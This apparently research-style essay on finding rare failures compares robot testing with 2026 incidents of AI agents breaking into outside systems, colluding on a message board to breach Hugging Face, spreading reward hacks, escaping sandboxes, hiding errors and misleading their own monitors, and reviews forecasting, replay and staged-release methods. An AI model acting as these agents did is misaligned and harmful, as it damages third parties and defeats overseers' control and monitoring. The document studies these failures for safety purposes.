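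Another approach is to estimate separately how often the robot meets a hazard and how often it fails when it does. Suppose a survey shows that robots drive towards clean glass about once every 1,000 miles. A company could then set up a pane in a car park and make 1,000 test runs at it. If the robot stopped every time, the upper bound would be 3 failures per 1,000 encounters, or 3 per million miles. The test runs would take an afternoon or two per robot, instead of a million miles of driving. For this to work, both estimates have to be right, and the test pane has to be as hard to detect as those on the street.

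Simulation can do something similar for thousands of hazards. In importance sampling, engineers make a rare event common in the simulator and then adjust the results to reflect how rare it really is. If clean glass is one obstacle in 100,000, they might use it in 5,000 of 10,000 simulated encounters. Suppose the robot hits the glass in 200 of those 5,000, or 4%. The estimated rate on the street is 4% of 1 in 100,000, or 4 collisions per 10 million obstacles. If the simulator kept obstacles in their natural proportions, engineers would have to simulate 2.5 million encounters on average to see one such collision.

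Importance sampling works only if simulated glass causes the same errors in simulated sensors that real glass causes in real ones. Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors and environments not yet accurate enough to replace road tests. The engineers must also know how common clean glass really is, and someone must have thought to include it in the simulator. Importance sampling can measure the risk from a hazard included in the model very efficiently, but it cannot find a hazard that is missing.

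Developers can use near misses to learn about events that nobody listed. Extreme-value analysis fits a curve to the closest encounters in a record, such as the smallest gaps between a robot and a pedestrian, and extends it to a gap of zero. Researchers have used it to predict collision rates from far fewer miles of ordinary driving than the rule of three would need, and others have adapted it to forecast rare behaviour in language models. The method assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. That is plausible for a robot that brakes a little late, but less so for one that does not detect a glass shelter at all. Such a robot may pass a hundred shelters at a comfortable distance and then drive into the next one, and its sensors would not have recorded how close it came to the glass.

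## Incidents with general AI agents, and how far the comparison with robots holds

An AI agent's break-in to a computer may go unnoticed, whereas a drone that hits a crane leaves wreckage. Developers found several of the agent incidents of 2026 only by searching old logs, weeks or months afterwards. Most of these incidents happened during training or testing, so they resemble Amazon's crashes at Pendleton more than the collisions in Tolleson or Chicago. But the agents reached other people's computers, while the drones that crashed at Pendleton stayed on the range.

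### A shop run by an AI model

An earlier trial did much less damage. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Willison's post, also titled *Project Vend*, lists its tools, which included notes, web search and the office's messaging system for talking to customers.

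The customers were mostly Anthropic's own staff, and they did not behave like ordinary shoppers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report that December on the trial's second phase, describes how Claudius had earlier lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss after mischievous employees goaded it.

Anyone who had watched children around a sidewalk robot could have predicted mischief. The tungsten cubes were harder to predict, but a developer did not need to predict them, because a till that blocked any sale below cost would have protected the shop regardless of the product or the customer's argument. No rule that simple covers the blue blazer incident, which seems to have been a different kind of failure.

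### Security exercises that reached real systems

The failures of 2026 were more serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

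| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
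| Internal research model | Tried to enter several outside systems and got into one | The model realised the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information | The model used up its computing allowance |

Other people's precautions limited the harm from the first incident. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. The public repository removed the package within an hour.

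When Anthropic first reported three of these incidents in July, it called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5. It had shown separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had said the system was real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It calls the other main fault recklessness, meaning the model keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

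Replaying the transcript with altered evidence supported that view. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route.

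The other models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command for aborting the task did not work. It then went looking for other machines, and tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. Its position was similar to that of a robot that calls its operator eight times and gets no answer, and much of the blame belongs to whoever set up the abort command.

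Before release, Anthropic had seen milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, but it had never run a test exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic has published enough to support the verdict "listed but not tested in that form". That verdict could not be reached for the drone and robot companies because their test plans were private.

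Agents have also exceeded their limits without a misconfigured connection. In a separate test that began on 25 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access on purpose. According to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the instructions identified the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. The institute still identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in the same institute's testing.

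### The cases OpenAI published

On 12 May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for a missing file. In many of these training environments, the company had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but over the following weeks agents obtained both through the store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team saw some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a breakdown of the store in early July did not know what it meant. Their staff repaired the store, which also erased the agents' messages, and the company resumed its security tests.

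By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. As at Tolleson, a warning had come before the worse event, and nobody had decided to stop because of it.

OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The persistence was clear from the message board, where 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but had read that the grading software also checked how they found it. OpenAI's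 version did not check this, so the later intrusion did not raise their scores. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run, some models had received rewards after exploiting their surroundings in unintended ways, which may have taught them to do it again.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was working on a more ordinary task, researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

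Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. It told the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

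Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases on a disclosure page by 16 October. Most dated from May or June. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that six cases published in September included models that hid errors and misused credentials.

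The list is incomplete, and its gaps are not random. Agents had also made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki for programmers. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it did not disclose this because the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Leaving out similar incidents makes it harder for outsiders to estimate how many kinds of failure remain unseen, because the Good–Turing method depends on counting repeats, and without them almost every failure looks new.

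No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. European law may have required the company to report it, since Fortune (2026) reports that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. Where disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most look worst. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models.

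Paying users also experienced failures. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that GPT-5.6 Sol, after its release, deleted files and whole databases without users' consent, although OpenAI had warned of risks. The entry is an AI-generated summary of a news article and gives little evidence about causes.

### Cheating that spreads

The agents on OpenAI's message board influenced one another, but an investigation after the fact cannot easily separate influence from similarity. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, separated them by experiment. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. (An agent that worked through several rounds counts once for each.)

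Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told any agent that could not do the task to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent therefore either failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of what each member had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but not the sentence.

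Agents cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% when it was already labelled as accepted.

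Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. A developer who had tested only the second problem could have used the rule of three to claim a cheating rate below about one in 1,000, but the rate on the first problem was hundreds of times higher.

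Results varied as much between models as between problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another research team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. All the problems involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it is unclear how often one would arise in ordinary use.

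AI agents can start exploiting a flaw without being prompted to. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the method had spread through a shared library, and the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

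### Where agents resemble robots

People provoke agents much as they provoke robots, but they can also persuade an agent to act differently. The two boys in Pittsburgh could block a robot but could not talk it into going somewhere else, whereas Claudius's customers changed its prices by talking to it. An agent reads customers' requests, web pages and other agents' notes through the same channel as its instructions, so the public can influence what it does. Trials with outsiders are therefore at least as important for agents as for robots.

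Updates can change the behaviour of both robots and AI agents. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs and employees found it more pleasant to use, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. Amazon's altitude fault may not have shown up until it rained, whereas Anthropic's tests did show a decline, though one too small to distinguish from noise. A larger test might have shown whether it was real.

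Copies of an agent also share its errors. All four runs in the Opus 4.7 incident mistook the same real company for the fictional one, just as two identical drones flew into one crane. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that when one copy starts to misbehave in a given situation, others are likely to do the same. Copies can still behave differently, though, because a model's output involves chance. When Anthropic replayed its internal research model's run from the point where the model had stopped its attack, the model stopped again in only about 5.5% of replays. The good ending was mostly luck, which a single run would not have revealed.

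The robot and agent incidents are most alike where a safeguard had the same weakness as the system it was checking. Coco's remote operator saw the bus shelter through the same cameras that had failed to show the glass. Anthropic tested whether its offline monitor, an AI model that reviews other models' work, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to the same conclusion as the agent, that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

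Removing the reasoning only partly solves the problem. In the internal research model's case, the monitor would probably have detected nothing if the model had not written down that it was causing harm. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and act if either run raises an alarm. The Cooperative AI Foundation also recommends monitors from a different family of models, which is sensible, although a persuasive false account of the situation might mislead those too.

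### Where the comparison weakens

A sidewalk robot's operational design domain may end at a city limit, but a general agent with an internet connection has no such boundary. There is fairly strong evidence that this makes new situations harder to anticipate. A question about medical spending led to a break-in at a health portal, a hazard few people would have listed for a research assistant. Unlike a robot, an agent also seeks out new situations. A drone meets a crane only if someone has put one up, but an agent stuck on a task tries one approach after another. At Hugging Face, some of those approaches used flaws that nobody had reported.

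Developers can set a boundary themselves by running the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from everything else. This works only if the isolation holds and the agent does not try to get out. In Anthropic's simulated coding tasks that could not be finished inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59% of runs and the later Mythos 5.1 in none. The tendency can evidently change a lot between versions, which is encouraging but also means developers must measure it again for each new one.

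Agents act faster than robots and reach further. Writing about groups of agents, Anthropic notes that present institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough. Speed shortens the time available to learn from a first failure, though it does not by itself make failures harder to foresee. The 27 minutes in DeepMind's simulation would have been too short for most safety teams to hold a meeting. But in the real incidents, noticing the failure was the slower step. OpenAI discovered the cryptocurrency payment of 26 June only in September, and Anthropic found its fourth incident, from January, in August. With prompt monitoring, speed could even have helped developers, because a fleet of agents gains as much exposure in days as a fleet of robots would in years, so rare failures should turn up sooner.

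Unlike a drone, which comes down over a dummy house exactly as it would over a real one, an agent may recognise a test and behave differently, which makes its behaviour in service harder to anticipate. Mythos 5 appears to have treated real systems as though nothing it did there mattered, the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in simulations tend to believe they are in one. When it rebuilt the incident as a simulation, its newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were fake. They were right, so the result cannot show what they would do if they wrongly believed that a real company's network was fake.

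Reasoning should give agents a major advantage over robots in the open world. The Pittsburgh robot's software could not work out what a vacuum tube was or ask anyone to lift it. An agent can recognise a situation that no designer listed, and sometimes it then does the right thing, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it reported Vaid's faulty test. But in these incidents, recognition was often not enough. One OpenAI agent wrote that its attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then mentioned the goal, and the attack continued, whereas the Pittsburgh robot stopped even though it understood far less.

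The ability to reason helps an agent recognise novel situations, but it has not yet made the agent's response easier for a developer to predict. One reason may be that instructions lose influence as the agent works. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Instructions given once, at the start of a job lasting ten hours or more, may have very little effect by the end.

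The last difference favours agents, because developers can test them far more cheaply than robots. This makes it easier to find novel situations before release. No robot company could stage experiments like Vaid's on pavements. Nor could it rerun a crash from one second before impact with a single detail changed, as Anthropic could when it reran its transcripts. Agents' logs also record nearly everything they did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep these logs for investigators, together with information about the system and its tools.

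Large batches of cheap test runs can still miss rare failures, however. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a batch of 3,000 runs would have had a 94% chance of containing none. The hard part was learning which conditions mattered. Once Anthropic knew, it built those conditions into a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. That figure is probably inflated, because the software running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour.

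Real use by a small group can supply some of that knowledge. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

Mistakes also do less harm when someone can undo them, but that depends on what the agent has touched. A developer can reset a sandbox in seconds, and a user with a backup can restore a deleted database, but nobody can undo the copying of files from a stranger's server. The Anthropic and OpenAI incidents began as routine training runs and tests, so a developer that relies on cheap testing has to be as careful about isolating the test environment as about the agent itself.

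## Methods for finding new failures in AI agents

Anthropic could rebuild the Mythos 5 incident as a test only after it knew which conditions had mattered. Finding such conditions before an agent encounters them in public is harder. Researchers have tried hiding surprises from developers, extrapolating from small samples, and replaying real work with a new model. Developers have to find the failures these methods miss by releasing agents cautiously or learning from one another's incidents.

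### Surprises hidden from the developers

Developers who write their own tests tend to include only the surprises they have already thought of. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, dealt with this by dividing the work between teams in its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Some teams invented novelties and others built agents that had to detect and cope with them, according to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023).

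According to *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tests, the SAIL-ON programme defined novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in an agent's model of the world. Implicit assumptions cause more trouble because nobody has written them down. A SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Mirror film across a path would be a new object, a mockingbird that attacks drones a new agent, and a crowd of rerouting robots a new interaction. A team that has tested its agent only on new objects can use the list to see which levels it has not tested.

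A formal theory by Boult and colleagues, summarised in *NovPhy*, defines types of novelty by separately considering the world, the agent's observations and the agent's internal state. This helps engineers choose a remedy. When a robot fails to detect clean glass, the problem is in its observations, so another kind of sensor helps. In the Mythos 5 case, the problem was in the agent's internal state, so more evidence that the target was real would probably not have helped.

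SAIL-ON used the board game Monopoly as one of its test environments. Evaluators had a library of about 45 to 50 novelties, according to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025). They periodically showed the developers a few already used, then ran the next evaluation on novelties that were still secret.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one agent's results. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three simple opponents. The evaluators introduced a novelty in one game and kept it for the remaining games. The novelty could be a new class of thing, a change to an attribute such as a price, or a change in how the game represented something.

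| Novelty | Difficulty | Detection accuracy | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% |
| New class | Easy | 40% | 71% |
| New class | Medium | 47% | 65% |
| New class | Hard | 48% | 29% |
| Changed attribute | Easy | 90% | 70% |
| Changed attribute | Medium | 90% | 94% |
| Changed attribute | Hard | 75% | 62% |
| Changed representation | Easy | 52% | 75% |
| Changed representation | Medium | 32% | 78% |
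| Changed representation | Hard | 32% | 82% |

Detecting a novelty proved to be a different skill from coping with it. The agent missed most of the hard changes in representation but won more often than in the ordinary game. It was better at detecting hard new classes, but won only 29% of those games, slightly more than the 25% that four equal players would average. The best rival team detected half as many of the hard new classes and won 43% of the games. A developer who measures only detection could therefore choose an agent that copes worse with novelty.

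These results come from agents much less capable than today's, and people still had to invent every novelty. All the novelties were limited to a board game, where the worst outcome is a lost game. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) described a plan to map the same types of novelty to military settings, which would be a harder test.

AI developers could use the same division of labour without the games, with a separate team writing unfamiliar situations and keeping them from the people who train the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI did something similar by building some of the model's alignment tests after training. Training cannot have taught the model to pass those particular tests, but it may have taught it to recognise tests in general.

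### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A test of 1,000 requests will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such failures in advance, using a form of the extreme-value analysis that traffic researchers apply to near misses.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on a language model giving varied answers to the same request. Two requests may both get a safe answer in testing, but one might produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion. They call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability, p, and estimate it by repeating the request many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.

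Jones and colleagues then convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. According to extreme-value theory, if the riskiest requests' scores are plotted against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, the points should fall roughly on a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 requests, they read off the score that only one request in 100,000 should reach and convert it back into a probability.

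A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In the invented example below, the factor is 0.75:

| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest request | Chance that it produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 1 in 178 (forecast) |
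| 100,000 | 3.89 | 1 in 49 (forecast) |

The developer in this example might not have seen a single harmful answer. But the forecast suggests that 100,000 requests will include one that gets a harmful answer about once in 49 tries, and a persistent user could keep repeating that request.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must have been far off, though mostly where the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

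They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under different instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but the model was only answering multiple-choice questions. An agent that picks the safe answer on such a test may still act differently after hours of failed attempts at a task.

The method cannot discover a new kind of failure, because the developer has to name the behaviour before measuring it. It also assumes that people will make the same kinds of request after release as in the test. The forecasts reached at most 1,000 times beyond the test data, while the most popular models receive billions of requests a day. Repeated sampling is another obstacle for agents. Jones and colleagues sampled up to 500 answers per request in one experiment, which is practical for short answers but much less so for ten-hour jobs.

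The method may be more useful once a model is deployed. Developers could keep refitting the line to real requests and restrict the model if the highest probabilities start to rise. Using real requests would also reduce the problem of unrepresentative tests.

### Replaying real work with a new model

Developers can also make tests representative by taking them from real use. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. An automated audit searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. AI graders then counted instances of 20 known kinds, and the researchers used the counts to predict how common each kind would be after release.

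OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is unusual because it compares its predictions with what happened. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the observed rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time on the same categories.

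A cruder forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, would have been about as accurate overall. The replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 in which the rate changed substantially. Developers care most about these large changes, but nobody can tell in advance which categories will have them.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, and engineers can fix these differences. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

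Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replays can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have caught it before that model's release. But they ran the audit afterwards, and calculator hacking was the only new kind in the period, so this one success is little basis for estimating how many others the audit would catch.

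Replays also help with testing models that behave differently when they suspect a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and nearly all traditional tests. A replay would therefore be less likely than a traditional test to make a model believe it is being tested, as Mythos 5 did when it made its mistake.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that change. Running an unreleased agent on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. An AI judge then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. The imitation fooled the judge 12% of the time without these resources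 and 49.5% of the time with all of them, about the rate expected if the judge were guessing.

This is impressive, but the runs came from OpenAI's own employees, and most of them presumably involved ordinary coding. The method also replays only the model's next turn. The break-in at Hugging Face developed over days, through messages between many agents, so a replay of one turn would probably show little of it. The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI puts its limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

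People also find new uses for a more capable model, and past conversations cannot include those uses. Similarly, a company could not learn how its library robot handles snow by replaying the robot's summer trips.

Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent auditor could still notice a large change with that level of error.

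### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before its planned launch. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

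Testing caught the decline in GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI acted on the result at some commercial cost. Anthropic, by contrast, released Mythos 5 despite slightly worse alignment results. OpenAI has not published the size of the decline, so it is unclear whether it had clearer evidence than Anthropic or a stricter standard.

Deception and unauthorised action were familiar failures by September, after a summer of incidents. The cancellation therefore shows that tests can catch known kinds of failure in a new model, but not that they would catch unknown kinds. A model withheld from customers can also still do harm if the company uses it internally, and an internal agent caused the Medicare breach. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe in both settings.

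### Whether the tests would detect a problem

METR has raised doubts about how much a developer can conclude from good results. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

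Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. A clean test result lowers that chance to about 1% if their tests would reveal the flaw nine times out of ten, but only to about 9% if the tests would reveal it one time in ten.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be hard to find.

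METR responded similarly to another part of Anthropic's case, on the automation of research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

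Developers can measure whether their tests detect problems by hiding known failures from their own evaluators, much as SAIL-ON hid novelties from agents. One team would train a model to misbehave in rare circumstances, and another would examine it alongside normal models without being told which was which. Anthropic's check of its offline monitor gave this kind of information, but only after the Mythos 5 incident. Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would only be an upper limit on how well the tests detect the natural ones.

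### Releasing an agent in stages

Tests can miss failures, so developers can use a staged release to limit the harm when one first occurs. The agent starts with few users and narrow permissions. It might be able to read files but not delete them, visit only approved websites, and need a person's approval for any payment. The developer removes these limits one at a time as the agent completes more tasks safely. Chicago similarly confined sidewalk robots to certain wards.

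OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages because of the model's hacking ability. In August the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations, and paying users and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers would have access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

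The rollout's first stage was meant to give businesses time to fix their vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That is a good reason for a head start, but a few days is too short to learn much about the agent's own failures. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the Medicare breach. Each stage has to last longer than the developer usually takes to notice a failure, or the next will begin while evidence from the previous one is still unread in the logs.

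One objection to staged release is that it is still an experiment on the public. Like a pedestrian who meets a sidewalk robot, the owner of a website that an agent breaks into has not agreed to take part, and the break-in harms that owner even if the agent has only 500 users.

Defenders of staged release can reply that it exposes far fewer people than full release. Suppose an agent causes harm once in 10,000 tasks. If a developer releases it to everyone at once and it performs a million tasks a day, it will cause about 100 harmful failures on the first day. If a first stage instead allows 2,000 tasks a day for 15 days, the agent will cause three failures on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. The developer can then pause the release and fix the cause. No amount of testing beforehand would have reduced the public's exposure to zero, since some failures appear only in real use.

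This reply is convincing for limited, reversible failures, provided that the developer notices them and stops. It is much weaker when a single failure could be catastrophic, because a small first stage offers little protection. It also assumes that the agent will be released one way or another, but the GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that a developer can decline to release one. Developers could answer more of the objection by choosing early users who understand the risk, restricting the agent to those users' own systems, and promising to compensate anyone else it harms.

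OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, so a first stage without failures does not prove that an agent is safe. Widening the agent's permissions also changes the conditions it operates under, so the developer should treat each stage as partly a new test.

### Learning from other developers' incidents

Aviation learned the value of shared reports from a crash in 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early after a misunderstanding over its approach clearance and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

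In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to close that gap. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports of near misses and mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names, warns people who can fix the hazard and publishes the reports in a database. In return, the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

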